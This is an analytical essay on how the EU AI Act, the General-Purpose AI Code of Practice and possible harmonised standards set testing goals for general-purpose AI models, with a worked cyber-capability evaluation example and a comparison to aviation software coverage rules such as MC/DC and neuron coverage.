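# Testing goals for general-purpose AI models in codes of practice and harmonised standards, and when testing is sufficient

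## What the EU AI Act requires and what codes and standards add

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents run on. Providers of the most capable ones must evaluate them for risks of large-scale harm.

Suppose such a provider is about to release a model. Its staff have asked the model thousands of questions about dangerous chemistry and had it try to break into simulated computer networks. Outside experts have spent weeks trying to get round its refusals. Someone must now decide whether this is enough testing. The Act specifies the purpose of the evaluation and, loosely, the quality of the methods, but not how much testing is required or when it can stop.

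The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), which providers may choose to sign, already adds detail to the Act's requirements. Harmonised standards may one day replace the Code. These are European technical standards that the Commission requests and that have a special legal effect.

### Which models the duty covers

An AI model is a component of a larger system, such as a chatbot, and users mostly interact with the system. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and fits into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. It sets no numerical threshold, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of these models, uses one. According to Steptoe's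 *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, a law firm's summary, the AI Office looks for more than 10²³ floating-point operations of training computation and the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video.

The duty to evaluate applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities". The risk must be able to spread at scale along the value chain and must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the risks the Commission counts as systemic include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents,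 loss of control over a model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

A general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent (European Commission, *Article 51*, online text as of 27 July 2026). High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. To make this definition workable, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A provider can contest the classification by demonstrating from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*,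 2025). Test results can therefore affect whether the duty to test applies.

Article 51 of the Act sets a numerical threshold for computation and requires the Commission to revise it when technology makes it outdated. The Act has no comparable provision for the amount of testing.

### What Article 55 demands

The core duty is in Article 55(1)(a), which requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out model evaluation using "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. The purpose of the evaluation is to identify and mitigate systemic risks, and it must include conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, did not change this duty. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the amendments marked, shows no change to Article 55.

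The Act's list of definitions now has seventy entries, but none for model evaluation, adversarial testing or the state of the art, the terms on which this duty mainly depends. People in the field use "model evaluation" to mean any structured test or study of what a model can do, tends to do or causes. Examples include a multiple-choice test of virology knowledge and an experiment that measures whether novices plan an attack better with the model's help. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model or its safeguards fail. Article 55 requires adversarial testing and a record of it, but does not specify how many people should take part, for how long or with what tools.

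The words "standardised" and "state of the art" are also in tension. A protocol becomes standardised when many parties have agreed on it and kept it stable for a while, but methods for testing the newest models change faster than that. A provider that used only standardised protocols might therefore fall behind the state of the art. The Act has no rule for choosing between the two, and a sensible reading is probably that the choice should depend on the purpose of the testing, which is to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

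Testing that omits a serious and foreseeable risk can hardly serve the purpose of identifying systemic risks, however many tests it includes. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so an evaluation that shows only that a model can produce a dangerous answer does not establish how probable the harm is. Besides testing for systemic risks, the provider must assess and mitigate them under point (b) of the same paragraph. But a provider that has tested widely and competently still cannot tell from Article 55 whether it must test for another month.

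Article 55 also sets no deadline for completing the evaluation. The Code sets one for providers that have signed it, requiring a full risk assessment at least before they place the model on the market.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The AI Office gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security reported, so a disagreement about whether a provider tested enough can now have legal consequences.

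### What the Code and a harmonised standard add

EU product law normally leaves technical detail out of the statute. Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, the "New Approach" has limited legislation to essential requirements and left the detail to harmonised standards. For example, a law on machinery can require guards to keep hands away from moving parts, and a standard can then give the distance in millimetres. Legislators don't have to settle technical questions they are badly placed to answer, and the detail can change without a new law. The approach depends, however, on someone being able to work out the technical detail.

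For general-purpose models, the Act adds a second instrument, the code of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes. The Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, are to aim for codes that set out specific objectives and contain commitments or measures to achieve them, with key performance indicators "as appropriate". A code could therefore set fairly exact testing goals, but the Act does not require it to.

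The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared with many stakeholders. Only one of its three chapters, on safety and security, concerns models with systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission promises those who sign it (the Signatories) less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they demonstrated compliance in other ways. The Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

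The first objective in the Code's safety chapter states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A Signatory that has done everything in the Code has a good argument that it has met Article 55, but the AI Office can still reject that argument.

A harmonised standard would put the provider in a stronger position. Under Article 40 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), the provider of a general-purpose model that conforms to such a standard is presumed to have met the corresponding obligations. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers on AI standards that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, and that only harmonised standards have this effect.

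The presumption of conformity applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only to the extent that the standard covers the obligation. If a standard prescribed how to keep records of red-teaming but not how long red-teaming should last, a provider that followed it would be presumed to comply on record-keeping. The provider would still have to justify the length of its red-teaming on other grounds.

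Suppose the AI Office believes that a provider stopped its red-teaming too early. If the provider had met a minimum set by a harmonised standard, the AI Office would have to prove that the evaluation still fell short of Article 55. If the provider had followed the Code instead, it could point to its adherence and to the Commission's endorsement of the Code, but it would have no presumption of conformity. A provider that had done neither would have to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55(2) for the Commission to assess. It would have to defend its whole approach to testing, and the Act also does not define "adequate".

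Only the second and third of these positions are currently available. According to the European Commission, the standards now in preparation cover high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. Article 40 also requires the Commission to request standards for the general-purpose duties, but only "as applicable", which leaves it some discretion over whether and when to do so. Under *Article 41*, the Commission may itself set common specifications for the same duties if certain conditions are met.

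Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published". A European standards body first publishes a standard, and the Commission then reviews it and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. If "published" refers to the first step, there would be a gap in which providers could no longer rely on the Code and the standard did not yet give them a presumption of conformity. The text also does not settle what would happen if the first standard covered only part of Article 55, such as documentation, and not the rest of model evaluation. The scheme would make more sense if providers could still rely on the Code for whatever the standard did not cover.

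### The firmer rule for high-risk systems

The Act contains a more definite duty to test in its chapter on high-risk AI systems, which are systems for particular sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants. Article 9(8) (consolidated text, European Commission, *Article 9*) requires the provider to test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's intended purpose.

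The metric is the quantity to measure, such as the share of qualified applicants whom the software wrongly rejects. The probabilistic threshold is a limit on that quantity, such as 2%. Because the provider must define both beforehand, it cannot loosen the limit after seeing a disappointing result. The metric and threshold are tied to the intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use that the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions. If the software is for ranking applicants for nursing posts in hospitals, the provider knows whose applications to sample and which errors matter. How many applications to test then becomes largely a statistical question.

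Under Article 9(8), the provider still chooses the threshold, and people can disagree about whether two in a hundred is appropriate. They can also disagree about whether the risk that remains after all precautions is acceptable. Article 9(5) requires that this risk be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify by whom. Article 9(8) still makes disputes more concrete, because an inspector can ask for the metric, the threshold and the date on which the provider wrote them down.

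Authorities can currently enforce only the looser of the two testing duties, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Its recitals mention the late preparation of standards as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

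Article 9(8) is hard to copy into the rules for general-purpose models because such a model has no single intended purpose. By definition, it performs a wide range of tasks and ends up in systems that other companies design. Several of the Act's other concepts also depend on intended purpose. The Act defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve that purpose, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from it. Without a single intended purpose, testers have no obvious population of cases to sample and no obvious error rate to limit.

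Declaring the missing purpose would not help a provider much. If the provider stated that the model is for general assistance and prohibited its use for weapons or hacking, no metric would follow from "general assistance", and many of the harms that Article 55 targets would come from people who ignore the prohibition. The provider also cannot fully fix the conditions of use, since the same model may behave differently once someone connects it to other software or gives it more computation to work on a problem. The Code's recitals acknowledge this and extend the risk assessment to such circumstances as far as they are reasonably foreseeable.

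Article 55 gives providers a risk to test against instead of an intended purpose. A provider can start from a particular harm, such as a chemical attack planned with the model's help, and ask who might attempt it, with which tools, and how much help from the model would be too much. The answers could guide testing of a general-purpose model roughly as the intended purpose guides testing of the hiring software. The Act leaves those answers to providers, codes and standards.

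## What a testing goal is and which ones the Code of Practice sets

A testing goal specifies what testing must establish, about which risk, under which conditions and with what confidence. Whether a provider has tested enough depends on the goal, because the same fifty tests can be enough for one goal and nearly useless for another. The Code sets some parts of these goals, and its drafters once planned to add numerical targets.

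### The parts of a testing goal

For example, a car manufacturer's testing goal might be to establish that a fully loaded car can stop from 100 km/h within 40 metres on a dry road. Braking hard on a test track is a test method, and the stopping distance in metres is the metric. The manufacturer uses an acceptance criterion, here the 40-metre limit, to judge the car, and an adequacy criterion, such as ten stops with each of three cars, to judge whether it has tested enough.

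These are easy to confuse. "Have experts attack the model for 200 hours" is a method plus an amount of effort rather than a goal, because it doesn't specify what the testing should show. "The model must score below 20% on a hacking test" combines a metric with an acceptance criterion, and a provider could satisfy it with a test of ten questions.

Testing can also be adequate without the result being acceptable, and vice versa. If thirty stops all take about 60 metres, the manufacturer has tested enough, but the car has failed. If the only stop so far took 38 metres, the result is good, but the testing is probably insufficient.

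For a general-purpose AI model, a complete goal has six parts:

- **Risk scenario:** who does what with the model, and what harm follows.
- **Claim:** the sentence that the tests should support or refute.
- **Model version and tools:** whether the testers use the model with or without its trained refusals, for example, and whether it can run programs.
- **Metric:** the quantity that the testers record.
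- **Limit:** the value of the metric at which the claim stops being true.
- **Confidence:** how sure the provider must be that the true value lies on the right side of the limit, given that any set of tests is only a sample.

The number of tests needed can largely be calculated once the metric, the limit and the confidence level are fixed. The scenario, the claim and the model version determine whether that calculation is relevant.

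### What the Code supplies

The chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter consists of commitments, numbered Measures that detail them, and appendices. It covers some of the six parts more fully than others.

| Part of the goal | What the Code supplies | What the provider decides |
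|---|---|---|
| Risk scenario | Four risks that every Signatory must analyse, and a duty to develop scenarios for each (Measures 2.1 and 2.2) | Which scenarios, how many and in what detail |
| Claim | A duty to justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable (Measure 7.2) | What each evaluation has to show |
| Model version and tools | A duty to match the expected use and the abilities of relevant attackers (Appendix 3.2) | The exact versions, tools and budgets |
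| Metric | Examples of evaluation methods (Measure 3.2) | The method, the metric and the scoring |
| Limit | A duty to define measurable risk tiers (Measure 4.1) | Where the tiers lie |
| Confidence | Standards of rigour, with "large enough sample sizes" as an example (Appendix 3.1 and glossary) | The sample size and the level of confidence |

Measure 2.2 requires Signatories to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk they have identified. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This definition rules out scenarios too vague to test, but it doesn't specify whether a provider needs one scenario for cyber-attacks or ten.

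The provider must build its risk modelling on the scenarios. Under Appendix 3.2, it must also try to bring out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could. A provider whose scenarios include only unskilled attackers can therefore test less rigorously than one whose scenarios include skilled attackers, even though both follow their own scenarios.

Signatories may never write scenarios for some risks. The four risks that every Signatory must analyse include cyber offence and loss of control, but not threats to fundamental rights. When a Signatory looks for further risks, it must draw on examples that include risks to privacy and non-discrimination, but it needs a scenario for these only if it concludes that they are systemic risks of its model. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, objected to a similar arrangement in an earlier draft.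 Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes fundamental rights, while the draft's list of selected risks left out discrimination and privacy.

Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations to be at least state of the art, to suit the model and the risk, and to cover the relevant modalities, such as text or images. The evaluations assess what the model can do, what it tends to do, what its tools and setting allow it to do, and what effects it has. The Measure lists methods providers might use, including question sets, red-teaming, simulations and "human uplift studies", which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. These methods can measure quite different things. For example, a question set may show that a model gives correct answers about how a type of attack works, while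 an uplift study may show that beginners still fail at the attack with the model's help.

The same Measure requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and the boundaries of the model's abilities. It doesn't fit the six-part scheme well, because testers who are looking for something nobody has thought of can't write down the claim and the limit beforehand. They can specify where to look and how much effort to spend, and they can turn a surprising discovery into a scenario with its own complete goal. Requiring a complete goal for all testing would be a mistake, because providers would then look only for dangers they already knew about.

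Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting and free of flaws in method. If the model saw the test questions during training, for example, its score reflects memory as well as skill. External validity means the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Success at breaking into a simulated network without defenders may be a poor predictor of success against a company with a security team. Reproducibility means the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that other researchers can check the work.

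The glossary gives examples of how a provider might demonstrate each quality. For internal validity, they include large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and statistical power (the chance that a test detects an effect that exists), repeated runs under varied conditions and close inspection of the model's outputs. Samwald and colleagues introduce the list with "may be shown by, e.g.", so none of the items is compulsory by itself. They also give no sample size, and no single number would suit every test. Fifty tasks may be enough to distinguish a model that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 10% of the time, but far too few to distinguish 10% from 12%. A sample can be judged large enough only against a limit and a level of confidence, both of which the provider chooses.

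An evaluation can also meet most of these standards and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a test of 5,000 questions about computer networks could have a large sample, no contamination from training data and results that an outside laboratory has reproduced. Whether those results are evidence about attacks on power stations depends on the test's external validity, which nobody can judge without knowing which behaviour the test is meant to represent. So the provider has to write a claim about what the test represents before anyone can fully apply the Code's standards of rigour.

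The Code comes closer to setting a goal in its provisions on protecting the model from theft. Measure 6.1 requires each Signatory to define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its protections should withstand. The glossary describes one class of attacker, non-state outsiders, as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. An engineer can design protections against that description, and an inspector can check whether they are good enough. For model evaluations, the Code refers only to the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and does not require Signatories to define a testing goal.

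The Code requires the provider to send the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks before release, though in some cases the provider may send an interim version first. Under Measure 7.3, the report must contain all relevant evaluation results, describe how the provider ran and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The five-sample minimum ensures that the AI Office sees some of the actual inputs and outputs, but it doesn't indicate how many tests the provider should run.

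### The performance indicators that the drafters dropped

The drafters at first planned to use the key performance indicators that Article 56 of the Act provides for. These indicators were still under discussion when the first draft came out, according to the drafting plan that the European Commission published with it. The law firm Latham & Watkins dates that draft to 14 November 2024. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published five weeks later, contained the first numbers.

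That draft proposed dozens of "potential" indicators, most with a percentage target. For the most serious level of risk, 80% of the evaluations in a Model Report were to be state of the art, and half of them were to have been reproduced through independent or repeat work. Of all evaluations in the report, 75% were to show high internal and external validity, and every one was to state its uncertainty. Larger providers were to spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research. The most demanding target was for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities. For the highest risks, the engineering hours spent on elicitation were to reach 75% of a benchmark taken from the company's largest non-safety project.

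The chairs called these figures preliminary, but they expected the final Code to contain more detail than the draft, especially in the indicators, and attributed any gaps to lack of time. Less than three months later, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), dated 11 March, contained no indicators. The chairs wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and that nobody should expect indicators in the final version. Their drafting plan gave no further reason.

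Providers objected to the target for engineering hours. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that a fixed percentage would lock in current ways of assessing risk and discourage companies from automating work such as red-teaming. This is a good objection, because a company that automated a month's work by ten engineers would have moved further from the target, although its testing might have improved. The paper recommends making indicators more "outcome oriented" rather than rejecting them altogether.

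The chairs had recognised this danger in the second draft, whose principles included that indicators should withstand attempts at circumvention and avoid unnecessary proxies, which are easily measured stand-ins for what matters. Engineering hours, for example, are a proxy for thoroughness. Providers could game the percentages of good evaluations more simply, by leaving out weak ones. If three of the five evaluations in a Model Report are state of the art, the share is 60% and the provider misses the 80% target. Deleting the two weaker evaluations raises the share to 100% but gives the AI Office less information.

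Opposition to detail continued after the numbers were removed. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another industry paper, calls several of the remaining requirements too prescriptive. Among other things, it objects to the proposed qualifications for evaluation teams, such as a doctorate, arguing that no standards exist for measuring an assessor's competence. The final Code keeps the doctorate only as one of several "indicative" qualifications. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that a number of large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. That was a serious threat to a voluntary code, though it doesn't show that the indicators were the reason.

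Civil society groups argued the other way. In its comments on the third draft, the human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) called for a standardised risk assessment framework that would not depend on individual providers' discretion. Its concern applies to the indicators, although it was not writing about them in particular. If each provider chooses its own limits and sample sizes, two providers can reach opposite conclusions from similar results, and outsiders have no common scale for comparing them.

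In the policy brief *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) describe the dilemma as a classic one for regulators of fast-moving technology. Rules that are too specific go out of date before anyone applies them, and rules that are too vague leave companies unsure how to comply. The chairs seem to have hoped that guidance would supply the missing detail. In a statement on the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they mention difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints". They recommend regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, and continuous guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the technology changes.

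Dropping the indicators removed less than it seems. Several had a target of 100% for something that the draft already required in every case, so they added little. Others set an exact percentage for something that was a matter of judgement. To check whether 80% of evaluations were state of the art, for example, the AI Office would first have had to decide which ones were, and the second draft's test for this was whether most AI safety researchers would accept the method as among the best. None of the indicators for model evaluations specified what an evaluation had to show about a particular risk, so even a Code that kept them all would have lacked complete testing goals.

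Two other changes between the second draft and the final text probably matter more. The second draft required each evaluation to target at least one relevant risk and to make the relevant pathways to harm, capabilities or effects "testable and quantifiable". That is close to a duty to write a testing goal, and the final chapter has no equivalent. The second draft also required providers to report the level of uncertainty in their results, a requirement repeated in the indicator with the 100% target. The final chapter requires providers to explain their uncertainty about how people will use the model and to allow for uncertainty in their safety margins, but it does not expressly require them to report the statistical uncertainty of each evaluation. Neither of the dropped requirements set a number that could become outdated. They would have made each provider produce its own numbers, much as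 Article 9(8) of the Act does for high-risk systems.

### A worked example

For a provider deciding what to test, the Code's list of risks is roughly as specific as the instruction "assess whether the model enables large-scale cyber-attacks". The list defines cyber offence to include both significantly lowering the barriers for attackers and significantly increasing the impact they can achieve.

The provider first needs a scenario, and it chooses one in which a criminal group wants to shut down a regional electricity distributor. The group has competent programmers but no specialist in breaking into networks, so it uses the model instead. The provider then has to test the claim that the model cannot reliably do the specialist's work.

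The provider next chooses to test the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because the claim concerns what the model can do and criminals will try to get round its refusals. The provider lets the model run commands and use common security software, and allows €200 of computation for each attempt.

The provider can base its metric and limit on work by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that want to follow the Code. One version sets a risk tier at the point where a model can solve, "with 50% reliability", hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR offers this threshold only as an illustration. The provider assembles 60 unpublished challenges of that length, gives the model one attempt at each and counts the successes.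 It sets the required confidence level at 95%.

The complete goal now reads:

> Establish with 95% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than half of its attempts at network break-ins that would take a median human expert eight hours. The model tested is the version with the fewest safeguards, and it has a command line, common security software and €200 of computation per attempt.

If the model's true success rate were exactly 50%, it would solve 23 or fewer of 60 challenges slightly less than 5% of the time. A result of 23 or fewer therefore supports the claim at the chosen level of confidence, as long as the challenges are a fair sample and the outcomes are independent.

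Suppose the model solves 24 of the 60 challenges. That is 40%, well below the limit, but the provider still cannot make its claim. The testing is insufficient, and the model may or may not be acceptable. With 240 challenges, up to 106 successes would support the claim, so a 40% success rate would be easily low enough. But the provider should fix the larger number in advance. If it adds a few challenges at a time and stops as soon as the result looks favourable, it will pass too often by luck. If the model had solved 45 of the original 60, the provider would not have needed to test further, because the result would already show that the model had crossed the limit.

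People could still dispute almost every choice in this goal. The 50% limit looks too high if attackers can try again. If the model succeeds in only 5% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and twenty attempts cost €4,000. The Code's security provisions describe attackers with budgets of up to €1 million. But a failed attempt on a real network may alert the defenders, so an attacker may not get twenty tries.

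The metric may also not cover part of the claim. METR's written description of the tier refers to damaging attacks that cost no more than human experts would charge, but the eight-hour test measures neither damage nor cost. The challenges may be easier than attacking real networks because nobody is defending them, or harder because a real attacker could trick an employee into revealing a password. The meaning of "a median human expert" also depends on whom the provider counts as an expert.

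The 95% confidence level is a convention. If the harm is a long power cut, a regulator might reasonably want 99%, which would reduce the permitted number of successes from 23 to 20 out of 60. But higher confidence usually requires more testing, and the right level for a given harm cannot be determined statistically.

The scenario also reveals little about how much more damage a team of experts could do with the model's help. It tests whether the model can replace an expert, which is one way of lowering barriers. The Code's definition of cyber offence covers both, so the provider would need a second goal for expert teams, perhaps with an uplift study in which professionals work with and without the model.

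Writing the goal down makes these disagreements specific but doesn't resolve them. One provider could set its limit at 50% and another at 5%, and both would have the kind of measurable tier that Measure 4.1 requires. If each model then solved 12 of the 60 challenges (20%), the first provider could report that its model was below the limit, while the second would have to add safeguards or hold its model back.

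## Why coverage rules from software testing do not carry over

In that example, each provider could calculate how many hacking challenges it needed, but only for one claim about one risk. It also has to know whether its tests span a wide enough range. Software engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. Their usual answer is coverage, which means listing the parts of a program and testing until the tests have exercised all of them, or a fixed share. Aviation authorities accept coverage as a stopping rule for airliner software, so it is a natural candidate for a code or standard on AI.

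### What makes a set of tests adequate

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart looked for a criterion that would guarantee that any program passing an adequate test was free of errors. Zhu, Hall and May explain in a survey of later research, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), that such a criterion must be reliable and valid. It is reliable if a program that passes one test set satisfying the criterion passes every such set. It is valid if, for every error in the program, some such set would reveal it.

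If a test criterion is both reliable and valid, a program that passes one adequate test set has no errors. Reliability means that the program would also pass every other adequate set. Validity means that any error would make the program fail at least one adequate set.

It is hard for a criterion to be both reliable and valid. Suppose a program should return the absolute value of a number but goes wrong for negative numbers. The criterion "test any two whole numbers" is valid because some pairs reveal the error, but it isn't reliable because the program passes with 3 and 4 and fails with −3 and 4. "Test any two positive numbers" is reliable because the program always passes, but it isn't valid because it can never reveal the error. Researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion has both properties for programs in general, and according to Zhu and colleagues they turned to practical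 approximations.

The survey defines an adequacy criterion in this practical sense as a function C(p, s, t) of a program p, its specification s and a test set t. As a stopping rule, the function returns true or false. As a measurement, it returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of the program that the tests have exercised. Choosing a minimum turns the measurement into a stopping rule. The value doesn't depend on whether the program passed, because the criterion applies to the testing rather than the product, like the ten stops with each of three cars in the braking example.

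Even as approximations, the criteria vary in quality. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, proposed axioms for such criteria and found that only two of five existing proposals satisfied them all. Industry was also slow to adopt the criteria. Zhu and colleagues observe that testing commonly stops when the money or time runs out.

### Coverage in aviation software

Suppose an aircraft's software should deploy the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after landing, when the wheels on at least one side are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. The program makes this decision from three conditions:

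> If (A or B) and C, then deploy.

A means the left wheels are on the ground, B means the right wheels are, and C means the pilot has pulled the lever.

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. One test with all three conditions true is enough here, because the program then reaches "deploy". Branch coverage, which aviation engineers call decision coverage, requires the decision to come out both true and false. Adding a second test with all three conditions false meets this requirement.

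Those two tests would miss a dangerous mistake. If the programmer had written "or C" instead of "and C", the program would still deploy the reversers when everything is true and do nothing when everything is false. But it would also deploy them in flight if the pilot pulled the lever.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests achieve this:

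| Test | A: left wheels down | B: right wheels down | C: lever pulled | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True | Deploy |
| 2 | False | False | True | Do nothing |
| 3 | False | True | True | Deploy |
| 4 | True | False | False | Do nothing |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 2 and 3 only in B, and tests 1 and 4 only in C, and the outcome changes each time. Test 2 would catch the mistaken "or", because the faulty program would deploy.

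Testing all combinations would take eight tests here, but the number doubles with each added condition. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) cites a count of the logical expressions in five airborne systems, and two of those expressions had at least 36 conditions. With 36 independent conditions there are about 69 billion combinations, which would take roughly 22 years to test at 100 tests a second. MC/DC generally needs at least one more test than there are conditions, so the minimum for 36 conditions is 37 tests.

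DO-178C, the guidance that aviation authorities recognise for airborne software, bases the required coverage on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. Verifysoft's *DO-178C Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* lists the severity for each software level, and Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists the coverage required.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Required coverage |
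|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | As level B, plus 100% MC/DC and a check that the compiled program corresponds to the source code |
| B | Hazardous | As level C, plus 100% decision coverage |
| C | Major | As level D, plus 100% statement coverage, tests with abnormal inputs and coverage of the links between components |
| D | Minor | 100% of requirements |
| E | None | None |

The percentage stays at 100 at every level of severity, but stricter criteria apply as severity increases. A regulator of AI models might want a rule roughly like this, with a stopping point that both sides know in advance and that rises with the possible harm.

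However, the guidance doesn't rest on a measured relationship between coverage and accidents. Zhu and colleagues wrote that the exact relationship between a criterion and the reliability of software that meets it remains unclear. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C for the US aviation authority. They report that the committee members who wrote DO-178C broadly agreed on nearly all of its objectives, but agreed little on the reasons for them and even less on why particular objectives belong to particular levels. A profession can therefore settle on a stopping rule without proof that it is the right one, so lack of proof alone would be a weak reason to reject a coverage rule for AI.

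### What a coverage rule presupposes

Coverage works in aviation because engineers have a specification, a way to recognise a wrong output, and a program whose parts they can list. A general-purpose AI model wholly or partly lacks some of these.

Hayhurst and colleagues explain that software requirements should form a finite list of verifiable behaviours and features. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model. Nobody asked for many of the capabilities that worry regulators, so a list of intended functions would leave them out. But a provider can write a verifiable requirement for part of the model's behaviour, such as refusing requests for instructions to make listed nerve agents. A complete testing goal, like the one about network break-ins, can serve as a similar requirement for one capability.

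Even DO-178C, the aviation specification, depends on a separate safety process. Holloway and Graydon point out that it treats correct software as safe only because that process is supposed to have put everything necessary for safety into the requirements. If the requirements are bad, the guidance may only ensure that engineers implement them correctly.

An **oracle** is any means of deciding whether an output is right. For the thrust reversers, the requirement itself is the oracle. Weyuker's earlier paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) deals with programs that have no oracle or whose output is too difficult to check in practice. Scientific software is a typical case, because people write it to calculate answers they don't yet have.

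For a general-purpose model, the difficulty of judging a test's result (the oracle problem) depends on the risk being tested. In a hacking challenge, testers can hide a secret string on the target computer and check whether the model retrieves it, which is a nearly ideal oracle. For instructions on growing a dangerous pathogen, the decisive check would be to follow them, which no responsible tester will do. Experts grade the text instead, and they may disagree. Whether a conversation manipulated someone may depend on what that person does weeks later. The assumption that testers have an oracle therefore fails only in part, but it tends to fail where the harm is hardest to reproduce safely.

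Comparison between models can sometimes replace an oracle. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested several neural networks built for the same task on the same inputs. If one self-driving system turns left and the others turn right, at least one of them is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the picture first. The method can't detect an error that all the networks share, and it is of little use in testing for dangerous capabilities. If three models all give working instructions for an attack, their agreement doesn't show that any of them is safe.

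A conventional program consists of statements and branches that a tool can count. The code that runs a neural network also has statements, but executing them all shows almost nothing about how the network behaves, because its behaviour depends on numbers learned from data. Pei and colleagues found that a single random input achieved 100% code coverage for most of the networks they tested.

The network's internal units can also be counted, but they are not tied to particular behaviours as branches in a program are. A programmer wrote the branch for the thrust reversers for one purpose, and a test that takes the branch exercises the behaviour it was written for. A unit in a network may contribute to thousands of unrelated answers, and a dangerous answer may depend on a combination of units that are each active in harmless ones. Coverage of a whole model would require a known link between units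 and behaviours, which current methods for interpreting networks do not provide.

Coverage rules also usually count an item as done after one test. That is reasonable for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but a language model that samples its answers may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as an alternative to code coverage. A neuron is a small computing unit that outputs a number, and a test activates it if that number exceeds a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated. One random input gave 100% code coverage but less than 10% neuron coverage, so more tests could still raise neuron coverage.

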